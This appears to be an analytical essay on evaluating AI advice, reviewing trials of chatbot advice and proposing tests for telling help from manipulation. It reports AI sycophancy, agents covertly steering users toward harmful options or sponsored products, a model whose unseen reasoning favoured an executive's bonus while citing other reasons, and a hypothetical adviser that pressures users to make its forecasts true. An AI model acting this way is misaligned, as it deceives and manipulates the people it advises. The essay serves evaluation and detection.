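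People can rate advice highly even when it has no clear effect on what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot at least 0.9 standard deviations above the human advisers for being rational, trustworthy and convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

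One likely reason is that the chatbot mostly went along with people. It affirmed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70. Since there is no correct donation, the trial can't show whether the advice left anyone better off.

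Ratings can also move in the opposite direction from results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied how people respond when an AI takes their side in a personal conflict. Sycophantic replies raised participants' ratings of quality by 0.38 points and their willingness to use the AI again by 0.51, but lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.53.

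Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advisers that worked against the user. They gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

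In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second agent and 60% with the third, compared with 28% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 36% for the neutral agent, which still leaves a large gap.) Yet 87% and 79% of participants found the two manipulative agents helpful, against 97.5% for the neutral agent. In the personal conflicts, 86% found the second agent helpful and 87% the neutral one, although the second agent's users switched to a harmful option about three times as often. A developer who relied on these ratings would have had little warning of the harmful choices. The decisions were hypothetical, and every participant talked to an AI, so we don't know how many would have switched after thinking it over alone.

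Reading transcripts alone isn't a reliable way to judge how much a model influenced people. In experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found that how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much it influenced them.

### Correct answers that don't reach the user

An AI system can also fail to help people with questions it is able to answer correctly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, said what might be wrong and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while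 a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action just as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

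Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users initially gave only part of the relevant information. The models' responses included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

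Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated users, who did much better and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores on this task were unrelated to those of real people in the same scenarios, which is a warning for methods such as RLHS that train advisers on simulated users. The researchers collected their data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Nobody in the trial was ill, so it measured the quality of decisions rather than health.

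### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people who had received advice whether they had later acted on it and how they were doing. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly represented the British population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and filled in questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life. Then they talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

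The researchers randomly divided participants into nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with the model, one for each combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps, and whether they included personal information about the user. The ninth group, the control, talked to the model about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, repeated the questionnaires and said whether they had followed any advice.

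By people's own account, the advice had a lot of influence. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had got tips about their hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

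To measure benefit, Luettgau and colleagues combined the questionnaires into a single well-being score and compared how it changed. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups were 0.09 below the control group, which had chatted about hobbies. The researchers think that talking about hobbies gave people a temporary lift, which could explain this gap without the advice having hurt anyone. At the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage from the advice was probably very small. Harm to a few people might not show in the averages, but the share whose depression or anxiety scores clearly worsened was about 6–8% in every group.

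The control group also spent 20 minutes with a friendly AI that gave them suggestions, so the trial compares two kinds of conversation. If both had helped equally, there would have been no difference between the groups. By the follow-up, scores in both groups had returned roughly to where they started, which is evidence against a large benefit from either conversation. But because every participant had a conversation, we can't say how people would have done without one.

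The trial also used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and a second model filtered out replies that looked harmful. People can start sleeping better within three weeks, but they need longer to find out whether a new career suits them. The effects of a single session may also differ from those of regular use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close to them the AI seemed. The researchers measured attitudes and behaviour towards the AI, not whether anyone's relationships improved.

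### Why "followed it and got better" proves little

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues contains a result that would look like a success if there had been no control group. People who followed the personal advice improved more than those who didn't. But so did people who followed tips about hobbies:

| Extra improvement among people who followed the advice | Advice on a personal problem | Tips about hobbies |
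|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Two to three weeks later | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The first row shows that people who went on to follow the advice were already doing better minutes after the conversation, before they had had time to act on it, so following the advice can't explain that difference. Perhaps they were more motivated to change their lives, or perhaps the conversation put them in a good mood that also made them more willing to act. Luettgau and colleagues add that some people may report both following advice and feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

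A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose half of an adviser's users are motivated and will improve by 10 points whether or not they follow the advice, while the other half won't improve either way. If 90% of the motivated users and 60% of the others follow the advice, 75% follow it overall. Motivated users make up 60% of those who follow it and 20% of those who don't, so followers improve by 6 points on average and non-followers by 2. The adviser's developer could truthfully report that users who followed the advice improved three times as much as those who didn't, even though the advice had no effect.

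In general, let $F=1$ for people who follow the advice and $F=0$ for those who don't. Let $Y(1)$ be how much a person would improve by following it and $Y(0)$ how much they would improve otherwise. The difference between the two groups is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid F=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid F=0]=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid F=1]+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid F=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid F=0]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the benefit of the advice to those who follow it. The term in brackets is the difference there would have been anyway between those who follow it and those who don't. In the invented case, the first term is 0 and the second is 4. Records of who followed the advice give only the sum.

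Subtracting the hobby column from the advice column wouldn't isolate the benefit either. People who act on a suggestion about gardening may differ from those who act on one about their marriage, and the gardening itself may do them good.

### Offering advice and using it

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who was offered advice, whether or not they used it, with everyone who wasn't. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial that did this at a large Chinese hospital, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers randomly chose which patients could talk to a medical chatbot before seeing the doctor, and took the results from hospital records.

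The chatbot was more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached warnings to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers link this to developers' fear of liability for harm from drugs. Care shifted in the same direction among patients with access to the chatbot. The share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

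These figures understate the effect of using the chatbot, because only 17% of patients who had access to it did so. If the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it, the whole change came from that 17%, and the effect on them was

$$\frac{4.6}{0.17}\approx 27 \text{ percentage points.}$$

This estimate applies only to the kind of patient who chooses to use a chatbot. The same calculation wouldn't work for the trial at the AI Security Institute, because a conversation can affect people's mood even if they ignore the advice, and the control group received advice too.

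Here the advice strongly influenced what doctors did, yet patients with access reported lower satisfaction with their visit. It is unclear whether these patients were better off overall, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know. They were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that could mean they had recovered or had gone elsewhere. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others needed, and the extra tests may or may not have been worth their cost.

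### A trial that separates foresight, help and steering

None of these trials asked the adviser to forecast how each option would turn out, so none can distinguish an adviser that sees ahead from one that brings its forecasts about. A trial could do so by combining methods that already exist. For the two jobs in the worked example, the adviser would first write down its recommendation for each user, along with the chance of staying in each job, both with and without its own later involvement. The researchers would store these forecasts where the adviser couldn't change them, and then randomly divide the users into three groups:

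- The first group never sees the advice.
- The second group sees it but has no further contact with the adviser.
- The third group sees it, and the adviser may do whatever it normally does afterwards.

After a year, payroll records would show who had stayed. Interviewers who didn't work for the developer, and didn't know which group a user was in, would find out how each user was faring. In the first group, 82.5% of users would still be in their job, and the average user would be at 62.25 on the welfare scale. The other groups would look like this:

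| Adviser | Advice only | Advice and later contact |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70% stay, average 76 | 70% stay, average 76 |
| Safe-choice | 95% stay, average 48.5 | 95% stay, average 48.5 |
| Coaching | 70% stay, average 76 | 85% stay, average 88 |
| Retention | 70% stay, average 76 | 95% stay, average 73.5 |

Researchers can use the first group to test the adviser's foresight, because the adviser can't influence people who never hear from it. About half of them take each job, so the researchers can check both forecasts. If an adviser claimed that 95% would stay in the ambitious job without its involvement, the researchers would see that the true figure was 70%. This check is weaker than a comparison of whole groups because users in the first group choose their own jobs.

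Comparing the second group with the first gives the effect of the advice itself. The safe-choice adviser makes users more likely to stay and lowers their welfare, while the candid adviser does the reverse. Comparing the third group with the second gives the effect of what the adviser does later. The coaching and retention advisers both raise the share of users who stay, but only the coaching adviser raises welfare.

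If researchers looked only at payroll records, the retention adviser would look better. About 40 users in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 70% to 95% in the share who stay. Detecting the 2.5-point loss of welfare would take thousands, unless the researchers had also recorded who wanted to leave.

Researchers should also allow for bad luck when they judge users' own decisions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers should compare people's choices with the best choice they could have made from the information they had, rather than with the outcome. This requires telling participants enough to work out the best choice, including how the researchers will score it. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI assistance, only 10 had told participants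 enough to do this.

Some problems would remain. Users in the first group will probably ask friends or another chatbot, so the researchers should record what advice they found and treat the result as a comparison between the model's advice and advice from ordinary sources. Users also know whether they received the model's advice, which may affect what they tell the interviewers. And a trial about careers takes at least a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A developer could address this by always withholding advice from a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users and comparing the users of each new version with that group.

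## Tests for telling helpful guidance from engineered confirmation

Most people judging an adviser can't run a trial of that size, and a developer who can still has to wait a year for the result. Six tests can help in the meantime. They examine different steps between the message and the score, so an adviser can pass some and fail others. The tests draw on philosophers' work on manipulation and on *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which sorts existing definitions by four features: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm.

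### Alternatives: were the forecasts for the other options honest too?

An adviser can make its recommendation look good by misdescribing the other options. To check for this, an evaluator needs a forecast for every option, written down before the user chooses, and some evidence of what happens to people who take the options most users reject. This test would catch an adviser that recommends the safe job and says only 20% of people stay in the ambitious one, when 70% do.

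Researchers can run a version of this test on language models when they already know the facts about each option. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments that gently nudge a model towards recommending a sponsored product. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option in 45% of trials and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 61%. A second experiment, in which the user had already asked to book a particular flight, measured how often the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and how often it then described that flight more favourably than the requested one. According to the paper's title, a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, probably because a table gives the same facts about every option and so leaves less room for selective description.

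An adviser can also mislead with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses synthetic tests to study a subtler method, in which a shopping agent influences the customer through its choice of questions. A careers adviser could likewise ask ten questions about job security and none about ambition, then give honest forecasts for both jobs, and it would pass this test while still sending nearly everyone to the safe one.

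### Selection: would the adviser have said the same if it hadn't raised its score?

In the most direct test for engineered confirmation, the evaluator changes what the adviser stands to gain, keeps the user's situation the same, and sees whether the advice changes. This test is hard to carry out because it concerns what the adviser would have done under a different reward.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no better on average, and quality can't explain why people picked them more often with one tool than another. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants picked one 22.4% of the time with a search engine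 that moved sponsored books up the results, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) looked for a similar bias in business advice. In one trial, a chief executive's bonus depended on an operating income of \$9.8 million, and the company was on course to fall \$30,000 short. Ending a research programme would save \$75,000 that quarter. The model worked this out in reasoning that the recipient didn't see, but its recommendation to end the programme cited the departure of the lead chemist and pressure on margins. The paper compared cases with different beneficiaries to distinguish sensitivity to the bonus from ordinary caution about investment. It doesn't claim that the model recognised a conflict of interest and hid it, and notes that models can mention the bonus openly and treat it as a legitimate business reason.

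*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests checking whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person. If it does so reliably, the influence is probably not an accident. An evaluator can apply this test without settling whether the system has intentions in the ordinary sense.

The selection test can pass bad advice and fail good advice. A sincere adviser with mistaken views passes because it would give the same bad advice whatever it was rewarded for. A tutor who is paid only when pupils learn may give good lessons but still fail the test, because the tutor would teach carelessly without that payment.

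### Path-specific objectives

Developers can also try to remove an adviser's motive for using certain kinds of influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call the *delicate state*. This is any part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a good reward and easy to do damage on purpose. Let $a$ be the action a system is considering, $\bar a$ a default action, $Z_a$ the delicate state that would follow action $a$, and $G$ the reward. An ordinary system maximises the expected value of $G(a, Z_a)$. A system with a *path-specific objective* maximises

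$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(a, Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

which is the reward it would get if its action had all its usual effects except those on, or through, the delicate state.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing in the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

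Suppose a developer rewards the retention adviser for its match rate and marks each user's freedom to leave as delicate. The adviser then gets credit only for the 70% who would have stayed without pressure, whether or not it pressures anyone. Coaching would still raise its reward, because it works through the user's skills, which the developer hasn't marked as delicate.

The method is less useful for the recommendation itself. If the developer treated the choice of job as delicate, the adviser would get credit for a match rate of 82.5% whichever job it recommended. That would remove its incentive to favour the predictable job without giving it an incentive to look for the better one.

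Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is therefore safe only where side effects are unlikely to do damage, which is hard to prove. It usually also needs a simulation of what would have happened under the default action, because experiments can't generally identify these effects over more than one step. Somebody must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* identifies this as a value judgement hidden in a technical choice.

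### Route: did the influence pass through the user's understanding and free choice?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to end their friendship. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Most accounts take one of three approaches:

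- Manipulation may bypass reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Read literally, this excludes everything Irving does, since Tonya still thinks about her decision. Read loosely, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.
- Manipulation may be trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, emotion or reason, as Iago does to Othello. This leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, which needn't mislead anyone.
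- Manipulation may be pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers nagging, but not deception, and most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

An evaluator can look for either trickery or pressure. The retention adviser uses pressure, and an adviser that falsely says the safe employer is about to close uses trickery. Several philosophers define manipulation as either of the two, although this definition doesn't explain why two such different things belong together.

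In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) describes a manipulator as someone who tries to get you to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons you may have for it. The manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) drops the need for a conscious intention and looks at what explains the choice of method. A video recommender that selects whatever keeps people watching can then be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be. This version suits AI systems that learn from outcomes, but Klenk acknowledges that it could apply to too many of them.

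Researchers can test whether persuasion works through the information it conveys by comparing people with an ideal reasoner given the same information. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) took transcripts of a persuasion game and worked out what a perfectly rational program would have chosen based on their contents. In one version of the game, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded people 51% of the time, but the same content would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. In another version, the figures were 66% and 17%. The information in the transcripts therefore explains little of o3's success.

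That doesn't prove manipulation, because people can have good reasons that a transcript omits. In 19% of all cases, the person chose better than the program would have, and the program would never have chosen better than the person.

The route test is good at catching lies and pressure, but it can also flag harmless influence. For example, making people organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, largely because changing a default takes effort. Bad advice can also pass the test, as when an adviser argues openly and in good faith for the wrong job.

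### Disclosure: would the influence survive the user's knowing how and why it worked?

An influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treats manipulation as hidden influence. An evaluator can test for it by telling users what the adviser did and why, then asking whether they stand by their decision. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that shows users a language model's manipulative tactics.

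The safe-choice adviser does badly on this test, because few users would follow its recommendation if it told them, "I chose this job for you because I am more likely to be proved right."

Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their e-book or take \$1 instead, and about a third kept the book. Participants chose again after learning about the experiment and which books were sponsored. Among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept a book still wanted it. When people received both warnings and labels beforehand, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without them. Most of this promotion would pass a test of only whether the influence still worked after disclosure.

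Some manipulation also happens with the target's knowledge. Klenk borrows Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, who cancels a trip to New York because her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may know exactly what he is doing and still give in. Klenk also objects that if noticing the influence were enough to prevent manipulation, we could blame victims for failing to notice.

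A better test is whether informed users would *accept* the influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly classifies an influence that people know about as persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Janice didn't agree to her father's guilt trip. If the retention adviser's users knew about its plans, they might still take the ambitious job, but they would tell the adviser not to contact them again.

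This version can fail too, because people sometimes accept influence that harms them. A gambler may know how an app keeps him playing and be glad that it does.

### Open options: could the user still change course, and was the measure of success left alone?

An adviser can easily predict that customers will still subscribe in a year if cancelling takes an hour on the phone. Critics call this design a "roach motel" because it is easy to enter and hard to leave. An evaluator can detect it quickly by comparing the time, money and number of steps needed to leave with those needed to join, and by finding out what happened to people who tried to leave.

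This test also catches influence that doesn't interfere with the user's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Joel Rudinow's story of a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward and fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him when the officer asks. An adviser could similarly tell the safe employer that the user is no longer interested. The user would then have a good reason to take the ambitious job, since it would be the only one left.

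The measure of success also needs protection from the influence of the advice. In King and Mertens's policing example, extra patrols can raise an area's recorded crime even if the amount of crime stays the same. Della Penna's rule for paid advice is that a report "must not write its own answer key". For the two jobs, the evaluator should define what counts as staying before the advice is given, and someone other than the adviser should collect the data.

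Losing options isn't always a bad sign. Nobody can undo an operation, and a person trying to stop gambling may ask an adviser to block the betting sites. An evaluator has to check whether the user chose to give up the options or the adviser removed them without the user's agreement.

### Welfare: did the user gain against the right baseline?

This test requires an estimate of how much better or worse off people are with the advice than they would have been without it. It identifies the adviser who steers users toward safe choices and whose users do worse than people with no adviser.

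Measures that are easier to collect may not show how much a person benefits from guidance. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* warns that knowing which product a model selects doesn't tell us how much the product helps the person. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search engine, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

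Advice can be deceptive and still pass a test based on an accurate estimate of welfare. The lie about the safe employer closing passes when it leaves the average user better off. So does a teacher's trick that gets a student into a course that later opens up better careers.

### The four advisers compared

In the comparison below, the safe-choice adviser gives honest forecasts for both jobs but doesn't say why it recommends the safe one. The coaching adviser tells users that it will help them, and it helps them for their own sake. The retention adviser doesn't tell users its plans.

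| Test | Candid | Safe-choice | Coaching | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: omits the 70% chance of staying without pressure |
| Selection | Pass | Fail: prefers the predictable job | Pass | Fail: applies pressure to be proved right |
| Route | Pass | Unclear: honest forecasts, hidden reason | Pass | Fail: pressure |
| Disclosure | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
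| Open options | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: makes leaving hard |
| Welfare, compared with no advice | Pass (+13.75) | Fail (−13.75) | Pass (+25.75) | Pass (+11.25) |

The retention adviser passes only the welfare test, and it fails that one too if the baseline is giving the same recommendation with no later contact. An evaluator who checked only for lies, pressure and barriers to leaving would find nothing wrong with the safe-choice adviser.

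### Three hard cases

*Encouragement that works only if people believe it.* In an earlier example, 70% of users stay in the ambitious job if the adviser says "70%", and 85% stay if it says "100%". If the extra users who stay are glad they did, the exaggeration raises average welfare from 76 to 88. The adviser may have exaggerated for their sake, and they can still leave, so the exaggeration can pass the selection, open-options and welfare tests. But it fails the route and disclosure tests, because it works only while users believe something false. It also distorts the comparison between the jobs, even if the forecast for the safe one is honest. Someone with a family to support might have turned down the ambitious job had they known it carried a 15% risk of having to leave.

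The case is different when belief makes the forecast true. On the difficult course described earlier, either "10% of you will finish" or "90% of you will finish" would prove correct once the teacher announced it. A teacher who says "90%" deceives nobody. She can even add, "People who expect to finish usually do, so you have good reason to expect it." If this doesn't weaken the students' confidence, her forecast can pass all six tests. But both forecasts would score equally well, so she can't improve her score by choosing the higher one.

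The school experiment by Rosenthal and Jacobson was less open. To avoid doing harm, the researchers raised teachers' expectations of some children but didn't lower them for any. King and Mertens note, however, that the researchers misled the teachers and apparently didn't tell the pupils or their parents.

*A false early deadline.* An adviser knows that a user always sends things in a day or two late. A job application is due on Friday, so the adviser tells the user it is due on Wednesday. The user sends it on Thursday night, and it arrives in time.

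The adviser meant well and the user benefited, so this advice passes the selection test and, for this user, the welfare test. It fails the route test because it relies on a lie, and the alternatives test because the adviser misstated what would happen to an application sent on Thursday. The lie can also close an option. Suppose 40 of every 100 such users would meet the true deadline, and the false one gets another 40 to apply in time. But five of the first 40, who would have applied on Friday, give up on Wednesday night because they think they are too late. The number who apply in time rises from 40 to 75, but five people lose their chance because of the lie.

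Klenk counts parents and well-meaning designers as manipulators when they choose a method without caring whether it reveals reasons, though he suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as with young children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more serious case, in which Irving manipulates Tonya to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. The manipulation seems justified, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. The same is true of the deadline. The adviser could say, "It's due on Friday, but you're usually two days late, so aim for Wednesday." If that doesn't work, the adviser could ask permission to give early dates in future. Like someone who sets their own watch fast, a user who agrees has accepted the method, even without knowing when the adviser will use it.

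A recommendation can be sound but made for a bad reason. For example, a recruiter gives honest forecasts for two jobs, then recommends the ambitious one because she earns a commission on ambitious jobs. In a similar example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Klenk suggests that she is still manipulating them, even if the arguments are good.

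For a typical user, the recruiter's advice is good. It passes the alternatives, open-options and welfare tests, and a user who learned about the commission could still check the recommendation against the forecasts. It fails the selection test, which matters more for other users. By the earlier figures, somebody who values a quiet life gets 96 on average from the safe job and 41 from the ambitious one, but the recruiter would still recommend the ambitious one. The selection test is therefore more useful for judging whether to trust an adviser in the next case than for judging whether a particular piece of advice was good.

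### Which tests advice has to pass

There is a good case for requiring advice to meet three conditions. It must leave users better off in expectation than a fair baseline would, or it isn't helpful. The adviser must not tamper with the measure of success, or its record is not evidence of anything. The influence must work through the user's understanding, or by a method the user has accepted or would accept if they knew about it. This last condition combines the route and disclosure tests. It allows the early deadline for someone who asked for it and rules out the retention adviser's pressure.

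The remaining tests only provide evidence. A deliberately false forecast for another option shows that the adviser misled the user, but honest forecasts for every option prove much less. A difficult exit is suspicious unless the user asked for it. Failing the selection test may show that an adviser engineered a match, but not that the match was harmful. If the coaching adviser helped people only to make its forecasts come true, its users would still average 88.

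Some people would drop either the welfare condition or the condition about understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes *process harm*, which comes from undermining a person's ability to reason and decide, from *outcome harm*, which requires a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. Process harm happens even if the attempt at manipulation fails. The paper contrasts its approach with Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

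Defenders of a welfare-only standard can condemn most lies by counting all their effects. They disagree with defenders of a process-only standard about a manipulator who knows best and never gets caught. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers argue that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target, but they haven't agreed on what else is wrong with it. Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, since manipulated people still make their own choices and much manipulation is benign, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Massimo Renzo argues against the welfare-only standard that even a kind manipulator imposes an end on someone who was entitled to choose whether and how to pursue it.

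The two sides also disagree about honest advice that turns out to do harm. Suppose an adviser truthfully says that 30% of people leave the ambitious job, and this frightens a user into taking the safe one, which turns out worse for them. Under a process-only standard, the adviser did nothing wrong, but under a welfare-only standard, it should have said "70% stay" if that would have led to a better choice. Both statements are true, but some evidence suggests that such wording affects decisions, with patients more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate.

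The encyclopedia argues that deliberately choosing how to present the figures can be manipulative, even though a doctor has to present them in some way. Some defenders of such framing disagree, arguing that a choice the doctor has to make can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. An adviser can reduce the problem by giving both figures, though it still has to decide which to give first.
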